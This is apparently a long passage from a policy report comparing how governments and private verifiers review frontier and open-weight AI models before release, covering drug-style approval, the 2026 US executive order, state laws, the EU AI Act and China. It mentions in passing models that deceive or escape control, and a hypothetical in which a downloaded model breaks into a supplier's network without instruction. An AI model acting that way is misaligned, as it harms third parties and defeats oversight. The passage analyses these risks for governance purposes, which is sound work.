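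Qualified people are also scarce. According to Khan, most of the private assessors that OpenAI's proposal relies on do not exist yet, and there are no agreed ways to measure some of the dangers, such as loss of control. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Licensing more firms would not create more experts, and the firms would have to compete with developers to hire them.

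Europe has long used a similar system for medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay private firms, known as notified bodies, to certify their riskier products, and national governments decide which firms may do this. One of these firms, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. After the scandal, the European Union made unannounced inspections compulsory and set stricter requirements for notified bodies. Fewer firms then qualified, and in 2023 the EU had to postpone its deadlines for certifying devices by several years because there were too few firms to do the work.

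A certificate can also do harm if it shields the developer from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Developers would then have even more reason to choose a lenient verifier, because its certificate could spare them from paying some damages. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

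Random assignment, central payment and back-checks would deal with much of this, but they would also remove most of the competition that supporters want. The government would need its own skilled staff to do the back-checks, which the design was partly meant to avoid. If a model's weights are open, outsiders could repeat a verifier's tests after release, but by then the government could do little more than revoke a careless verifier's licence.

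## Whether drug-style approval fits AI models

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his testimony among several calls for such an agency. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, later said the Trump administration was considering requiring developers to prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played this down, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay opposing the idea. A licensing agency could refuse a release, which the auditors in the White House accord cannot do.

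### Testing plus a veto

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's review deadlines, has also examined whether its methods would suit AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as the power to require a company to test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, combined with the power to allow or block that step based on the results. A government can have one power without the other. For example, a 2023 executive order, since revoked, made some AI developers report test results but gave officials no veto.

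Each power makes the other more effective. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they cannot sell without approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will soon need again. The same incentive should work on large AI developers, but not on someone who downloads a model, retrains it and posts the result once.

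Carpenter and Ezell list several conditions that make approval workable for drugs. The table shows how the main ones apply to AI, before and after a developer publishes the weights.

| What approval relies on | New drug | Frontier model before release | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | The molecule does not change | The developer can retrain it or add new software around it | Anyone can retrain it |
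| Known harms and large samples | Trials count liver damage or deaths | Testers have few agreed measures of severe danger | Testers must also anticipate other people's changes |
| Tests that officials can see | Hospitals and ethics boards take part in registered trials | Most tests happen inside the company | People who modify the model need not test it |
| Development that officials can see | Unapproved drugs are hard to sell through doctors and insurers | Large training runs need large data centres | Fine-tuning needs far less computing power |

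Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. They think that the conditions may not exist yet but could develop.

### What counts as the product

Regulators can pool evidence from thousands of patients who take a drug because they all take the same molecule. But an AI model's abilities can change with fine-tuning or with the tools it can use, so regulators would have to decide how large a change requires a new approval and whether evidence of harm from one version applies to another.

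Lawmakers have often proposed regulating only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, such as the 10^26 operations in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training computation is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, but it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Part of its ability came from computation it used while answering, which the threshold did not count. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation a company spends on generating training data. Companies could then design their models to stay just under the threshold.

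The FDA has a partial solution for medical software that changes after approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) explains that a developer can agree on planned changes with the agency and then make them without a new approval. An AI agency could do the same for closed models, which developers update often.

An open-weight model is easier to define at release, because the weights are a fixed file. Officials could check that the published file matched the one they had tested. But someone could post a modified copy the same day, and any plan officials had agreed with the original developer would not bind that person.

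The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its risks against. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the technology industry, therefore thinks FDA-style review fits particular applications better than the underlying models. But how to review applications is also unsettled, and in August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to medical devices that use generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

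### Harms that nobody can put a number on

If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, and doctors know to check the liver. Running 3,000 harmful prompts through an AI model gives much weaker assurance, because an attacker can keep searching for a prompt the testers missed.

Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance about AI. In the first, called Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible harms but cannot assign probabilities to them. In the second, they cannot even list the harms. Banking regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they tested whether institutions could survive a downturn but did not imagine a bad enough fall in house prices. Testers who try to make an AI model misbehave can likewise miss dangers they haven't thought of.

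The burden of proof is much heavier for an AI model than for a drug. If a developer had to show that a catastrophe was impossible, its evidence would always be inconclusive and the agency would have to refuse every capable model. Carpenter and Ezell warn against responding to every imaginable disaster with the tightest restrictions. An agency would need to specify how much evidence was enough, much as Congress did for drugs when it required "substantial evidence" from controlled trials instead of certainty.

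An agency could use worst-case fine-tuning to assess open-weight models. It could require the developer to test its model against an attacker with a stated budget and skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. No test can cover every modified copy, but other researchers could check the results of this one.

A fault in a widely used AI model can appear in thousands of products built on it, whereas a drug's side effects mainly harm the person who takes it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicines. They also note that an unsuccessful drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf, but thieves could copy an AI model before its developer applies to release it. This raises the question of whether some approvals should come before training.

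### What an agency would learn

Supporters of an agency think it could start work before reliable tests exist, because requiring approval would give companies a reason to develop them. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who wrote that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency pushed companies to find out. The review of older drugs that began in 1966 supports her point, because many companies had never run the trials that could have confirmed their claims.

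The institute also wants developers to produce evidence of their models' benefits. Without that evidence, an agency could reject the most dangerous models but could not judge whether a moderate risk was worth taking. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta published no such evidence with their open-weight models. The institute does not say whether the United States should create a new agency, but thinks regulators could adopt some FDA methods without one.

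The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, goes further and recommends approval before release. It interviewed 20 experts and compared AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. Under its proposal, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, document its data and go through outside audits. The regulator would make the final decision and could inspect the evidence itself, whereas METR sees only what a company agrees to show it.

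According to the institute, approval works best once a risk is identifiable but before it can spread. The regulator would at first rely mainly on disclosure and exploratory tests, then set firmer standards as it learned. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar path, in which governments could start with registration, reporting and records of accidents, then add a veto when tests improve. American drug law developed this way, beginning in 1906 without the power to stop a drug before sale. Europe's drug rules later became stricter and closer to America's, so differences between countries do not always lead to the weakest standard.

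But drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe AI accident could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it. Learning from early mistakes is especially dangerous with open weights, because no one can recall the copies people have already downloaded. When a company sold a poisonous sulfanilamide elixir in 1937, the FDA could seize the remaining bottles.

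An agency could ease this problem by requiring staged deployment. It could first approve access for vetted researchers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests, then access through an API, and decide whether to allow release of the weights only after several months of experience. That experience would reveal ordinary faults and some kinds of misuse, but not what people could do by retraining the model.

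The institute also describes a weakness in how the FDA handles some medical devices, which companies can get cleared by showing that they resemble one already on the market. Reviews of this route found "predicate creep", in which each new device differs slightly from the last until the newest has little in common with the original. An AI agency would let risk build up in the same way if it approved any open-weight model that was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

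### Delay and the cost of applying

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that an agency as cautious as the FDA would do even more damage in AI than the FDA does with drugs, because one model may help doctors read scans, researchers find drugs and companies repair security flaws. A slow decision on one model could therefore hold back the whole economy.

The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models stay current. This comparison exaggerates the likely delay, because most of a drug's development time goes into research and trials rather than the FDA's decision. Even so, if a model would stay current for a year, a ten-month review would leave it only two months of use, while a 30-day review would leave it 11.

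How much people lose by waiting for approval also depends on what they can use in the meantime. They would still have older models, so they would lose only the improvement. A delay in releasing open weights could matter even less if the developer offered the same model through an API during the review. A hospital that could not send patient records to an outside company would still have to wait, as would researchers who needed the weights.

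The essay's second objection is that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot afford the lawyers and long reviews that large companies can. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could limit competition, and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. This is risky for open-weight models, because a small laboratory may have no users on the day it publishes a powerful model and a million a month later. Any lighter requirements would therefore have to depend on what the model can do.

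In *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, considered a lighter arrangement in which developers would notify a regulator before selling a lower-risk system. It thought this could reduce harm but might also slow or discourage development.

Another objection to drug-style approval is legal. The essay argues that requiring permission to release a tool that generates speech resembles unconstitutional censorship before publication. The AI Now Institute also expects free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. The objection may be stronger for open weights, because releasing them means publishing a file.

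Instead of approval, the essay recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. Once a model's weights are public, responders could do little more than warn people and help them repair vulnerable systems.

### Regulating the company or the use

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as organisations instead of approving each model. A law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It could require the company to report regularly on its models' dangerous abilities, protect its secrets and disclose major decisions before acting on them. Officials would not have to decide what counts as a new model, and small companies would be exempt.

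Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually cannot become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later. A closed AI model is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on how the developer monitors and protects it every day. But this kind of supervision takes many people, and Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

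Once a developer publishes the weights, the model becomes more like a drug that has left the factory. Good management at the company can no longer make existing copies safer, but other people can make them more dangerous. Supervising the developer would therefore help most before release, and a regulator that could block the release would again be exercising a form of approval.

A spending threshold would also miss a developer that built a dangerous model for $200 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities become common in models well behind the most advanced ones. Open releases are one of the main ways this could happen. If it does, they say, governments might consider restricting who may possess powerful models, though this would seriously reduce personal liberty. They have more confidence in strengthening critical infrastructure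 against attack.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose relying mainly on rules about how people use AI. A user usually cannot detect a model's tendency to deceive that arose during training, and such rules can burden harmless users. Under one Texas proposal, a small business might have needed to assess the effects of advertising a job on social media. The AI Now Institute is more favourable to checks on particular uses. Such checks could cover a hospital that runs a modified open-weight model, but a criminal running the same model at home would ignore them.

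### One gate and no recall

Approval happens once, but the FDA can still limit harm after a drug goes on sale. To show how much this matters, the example below assumes that harmful products would do 100 units of harm if nobody reviewed or withdrew them, that withdrawal prevents 90% of the harm from drugs already on sale, and that an agency's tests prevent 80% of the harm from unmodified products. In the last column, half the harm comes from modified copies, and the tests prevent only 30% of that half.

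| | Drug | Open-weight model nobody modifies | Open-weight model with modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without approval | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm with approval | 2 | 20 | 45 |
| Harm that approval prevents | 8 | 80 | 55 |

With these invented figures, approval prevents almost seven times as much harm from open-weight models with modified copies as from drugs, but the harm that remains is also more than 20 times as large. The decision before release is more valuable because open weights can't be recalled, but less reliable because people can modify the model later.

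The difference would be smaller if withdrawing a drug prevented less of the harm. If withdrawal prevented only half, approval would prevent 40 units of harm for drugs. The FDA's powers after approval are weaker than its power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

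An AI agency would also lack most of the FDA's options between approval and refusal. People who download a model can ignore a warning, and a study that finds a danger after release can affect only decisions about later models. Limited access before release is the main option left in between.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes requiring hosting sites such as Hugging Face to suspend models that prove harmful, but this would not affect private copies. A national agency could not bind foreign developers, so it would have the most influence when few developers could build such a model. Its decision would be most useful if it tested the model with the changes a capable attacker might make after release.

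## Government review of AI models as it now stands

Developers can publish a model's weights in the United States, the European Union or China without government permission. All three still examine some models, and China can keep a chatbot off its market. The table compares the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| | Who decides on release | On what evidence | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
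| US federal review | The developer, under pressure from the White House | Government tests of hacking ability, using secret benchmarks | Reportedly exempt if the developer is American |
| California | The developer | Its own risk assessment, which it publishes in summary | Included if the model is large enough |
| European Union | The developer, though the European Commission can order a withdrawal | The developer's assessment, sometimes with outside evaluators | Included if the model is large enough |
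| China | The internet regulator, for services offered to the Chinese public | The company's own tests, mostly of what a chatbot says | Outside the rules until someone builds a public service on them |

### The June 2026 executive order

Federal officials have tested some AI models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI were early signatories. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

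Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that made the review voluntary.

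Under the order, agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", selected organisations that get the model early to strengthen their defences. An early draft allowed the government 90 days, while companies wanted 14, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

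The order gives the government no power to refuse a release, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for publishing or releasing a model. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Commerce Department could still examine such a model under its separate agreements.

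The NSA director helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. The FDA also writes and applies its own standards, but it publishes them, and a company can challenge a refusal in court, as Hynson did over Lutrexin. A developer that disagrees with the NSA may not know how close its model came to the threshold, because the benchmarks are classified.

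### The August framework and open weights

Officials presented the detailed rules to companies on 4 August but did not publish them. Nolan (2026) describes some of their contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, citing people familiar with the rules. Under the rules, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's staff may face limits on using it.

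According to Nolan's source, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the criteria for including a model in the review. A developer and the White House could therefore disagree about whether the developer had ignored the framework.

*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (Watson and Rinaldi, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued to obtain it under freedom-of-information law. The government sent the group 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

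The June order does not mention open weights, but it defines a covered model by its hacking ability, so a strong enough open-weight model could qualify. Three people familiar with the policy said the August framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies, such as Nvidia.

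These reports don't make clear whether the review covers foreign open models. This may matter little in practice, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA. Whether the review covers American open models is also less settled than the August reports suggested. Officials were reportedly planning to include powerful ones later that month, and the question was still unresolved in October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

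Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government used a compulsory power, export controls, to bar non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even inside the United States. Both models went offline, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's citizenship. The ban had ended by 4 August, when Ramkumar's article linked to a *Journal* story announcing its end.

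The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The department's testing centre appears to have examined the model a few days earlier, and its leader was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The test results seem to have had little effect. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells competing models.

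The ban was the strongest action an American government had taken against a released model, and it seems to have depended more on access to the president's circle than on test results. It may still have been justified. But the government published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance, so other developers could learn little from the case about which models were safe to release.

The order worked because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, people abroad would still have had their copies even if the company obeyed the order. American export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, so publishing the weights could have put them outside the legal authority the government used.

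### Why companies treat a voluntary review as binding

Industry executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised a safety concern. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. After the action against Anthropic, other companies had reason to believe that a dispute with the White House could cut off their access to customers.

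Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. A 30-day wait would cost its developer $300 million in sales, and a six-month shutdown would cost about $1.8 billion. If skipping the review raised the chance of such a shutdown by more than about 17 percentage points, the developer would lose less on average by submitting the model, and might do so even if it thought the review useless.

Customers and investors add to the pressure on developers to take part. A bank choosing between two models might ask why the developer of one had refused a security review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, from the law firm Taft, warns that taking part may become an industry norm. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light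 regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The threat of a shutdown is much weaker for a model with open weights, because nobody can switch off the copies and a developer that gives the model away has no sales of it to lose. Large companies that publish weights have other business to protect, including government contracts and closed models. A small laboratory with neither would have much less reason to volunteer for review.

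Informal pressure can also leave less of a public record than a formal approval process. When the FDA refuses a drug, it has to give reasons, and it now publishes many of its refusal letters. If officials privately persuade a developer to delay a model, outsiders may never learn that they did so or what evidence they had.

### Changes at the testing centre since the summer

The Commerce Department's testing centre, known until this autumn as CAISI, used to publish reports on the models it examined. In June, administration officials told it to pause the reports while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Journal*. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

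The White House has also taken closer control of the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The following month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

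Closer contact could help the centre's findings reach decision-makers, which apparently did not happen with Fable. It also makes the testers more dependent on officials who may want a particular answer. Publishing the results would let outsiders check for such influence, but the centre has stopped publishing them.

A White House task force on AI held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. It commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over models, and one of its leaders is building a system for companies to report incidents. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines that six companies accepted in December under the White House Accord are voluntary.

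### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose whether outside evaluators took part.

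Developers must report serious incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state cannot refuse or delay a release, but it can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a developer failing to follow its published framework. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

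*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains why the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, and lawmakers would otherwise risk locking in bad rules too early or acting too late. This approach produces useful evidence about closed models, whose developers can correct a fault that an incident report reveals, but the same report on an open-weight model could help only with the next model.

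SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, because it treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as a release. But its threshold of 10^26 operations excludes most models. CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI in which only three models exceeded the threshold: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The count relies on outside estimates because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. An efficient open-weight model could be dangerous and still fall well below the threshold.

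New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has similar thresholds and duties. Lawmakers removed several stronger provisions before the final text. The version they passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the first judgement, and the state would have had to challenge it in court, so this was not approval regulation. An earlier draft had a lower spending threshold for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's answers. CSIS thinks DeepSeek-R1 probably prompted that provision.

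New York and California dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after industry objected. Illinois lawmakers kept one in SB 315, which they had approved by June 2026. The bill would require covered developers to use a third-party evaluator, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used one. As CSIS describes the three measures, none lets the state block a model's release.

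### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including foreign companies. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Epoch AI counted about 18 models above the EU threshold. The European AI Office can add smaller models to this category if it considers them dangerous.

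Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European list of risks is longer than those of the American states, and the accompanying Code of Practice includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act lets developers carry out the evaluations themselves. The Code, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply, goes further and calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions:

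- A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared.
- It can also do without them if it has searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 working days.

The Code allows the first exception only if the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. This limits the gradual build-up of risk that can happen when each developer compares its model with the last one. The developer must also know of no other change that would increase the risk. Publishing the weights of a model that resembles a closed one would probably count as such a change, because it removes the developer's control over use.

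The second exception is harder to defend. Good evaluators are scarce, and a developer is most likely to find none when the danger is of a new kind, yet the developer then only has to take the extra uncertainty into account. CSIS reports that companies thought the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who helped lead work on the Code's safety chapter, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Meta, a major publisher of open weights, refused to sign the Code in 2025. It must still comply with the Act, but can show compliance in other ways.

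The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrower than the reported American one. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users do not qualify. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so an open-weight model in that category has the same safety duties as a closed one.

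The law has much less effect on people who modify the weights. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original's training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance.

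Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can order a model withdrawn, which is the nearest thing in European law to a veto. Companies that signed the Code generally send their full safety report by the day of release. If the Commission found a serious fault a month later, it could make the developer take a closed model offline. If the weights were open, it could fine the developer and have the official files removed, but existing copies would stay in use.

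### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring government approval before launch. A company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for registration before launching, so the regulator can keep a service off the market.

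The company produces most of the evidence, as in drug regulation. A 2024 technical standard describes the tests the company should run, which use a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer.

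The second limit is useful because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. But these tests mostly concern the content of answers, including whether they contradict the state's political values. A model could pass them and still be dangerously good at hacking, so the standard offers little reassurance about the severe risks that worst-case fine-tuning is meant to measure.

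The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exclude research and development that does not reach the public. A company therefore does not have to register just to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek must register to run its chatbot for Chinese users, but under these rules it does not need the regulator's consent to put the same model's weights on Hugging Face. Someone who downloads the weights and launches a public chatbot in China would have to register that service.

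## Proposals for outside review of open-weight releases

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor the marginal risk of open-weight models and be ready to act, but not to restrict the models yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. That December, senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created a review office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models and cloud providers. The bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

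### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ most over whether a developer would need permission before a release.

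Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill. The July version would have barred states from making their own rules on several of the subjects it covers, and the revision drops that ban. Both versions rely on private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. The details in the table come from the July text.

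| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, plus a licensed private verifier if the company is very large | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who may refuse | The commerce secretary, if the risk of catastrophe is imminent | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
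| Who carries the burden of proof | The secretary | The developer, if the licence works like drug approval | Unclear: the model must meet government standards, but the secretary has to act to block it |
| Who is liable | The developer, under existing law; verifiers are mostly immune | Hashim and colleagues do not say | The developer, for unintended actions its model takes against third parties |
| When it would apply | Rules within 180 days; most company duties after at least a year | Hashim and colleagues do not say | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
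| Open weights | Publishing them counts as deploying the model | Hashim and colleagues do not say | Hashim and colleagues do not say |
| Modified copies | An emergency order can cover them, but binds only the developer and people acting with it | Hashim and colleagues do not say | Hashim and colleagues do not say |

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

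But the bill does not require anyone to apply the test before a release. A private verifier applies it to the developer's precautions in general and reports at least every six months. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years need a verifier. If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the required reports, but not for rejecting the verifier's advice.

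A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order. The 1962 drug law does the reverse, keeping a product off the market when the case is inconclusive. Expiry dates protect developers from an official who never decides, but they are risky for open weights. If the government could not support a fresh finding on day 91, the developer could publish the weights, and no later order could undo that.

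The July text covers open weights in its definition of deploying a model, which includes letting other people copy and modify it. Publishing the weights of a model already offered through an API can also count as a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a new report with the results of any risk assessment. The developer is allowed to publish this report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for the report to influence the decision to release them.

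An emergency order also covers models made by altering the original weights. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. A hosting site that kept offering the files after learning of the order might count as acting in concert with the developer, but a court would probably have to decide.

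The bill would not cover many open-weight models, because it has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law. The regulator could raise this threshold to exempt harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but could not lower it to cover dangerous models that need less computation.

The MONITOR Act is the proposal closest to drug approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with private verifiers doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does in practice. The requirement would cover the publication of weights unless the bill exempted it. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had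 praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before the company used them internally and before release. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the bill in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Her remark suggests that developers should carry at least part of the burden of proof. The draft would also let the government's testing centre make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow.

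The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would be difficult to apply to open weights. Suppose a business downloads a model to sort its email, and the model breaks into a supplier's network without being told to. The developer might have to pay the supplier. If a criminal tells the same model to break in, the rule may not apply, because the criminal, at least, intended the action. If someone has retrained the model since its release, a court would also have to decide whether it is still the developer's model.

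In September, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI rules, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The other organisations included Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, one of the outside testers of Inkling. The SAFE AI Act, unlike the revised FRONTIER Act, would meet the demand for binding government standards.

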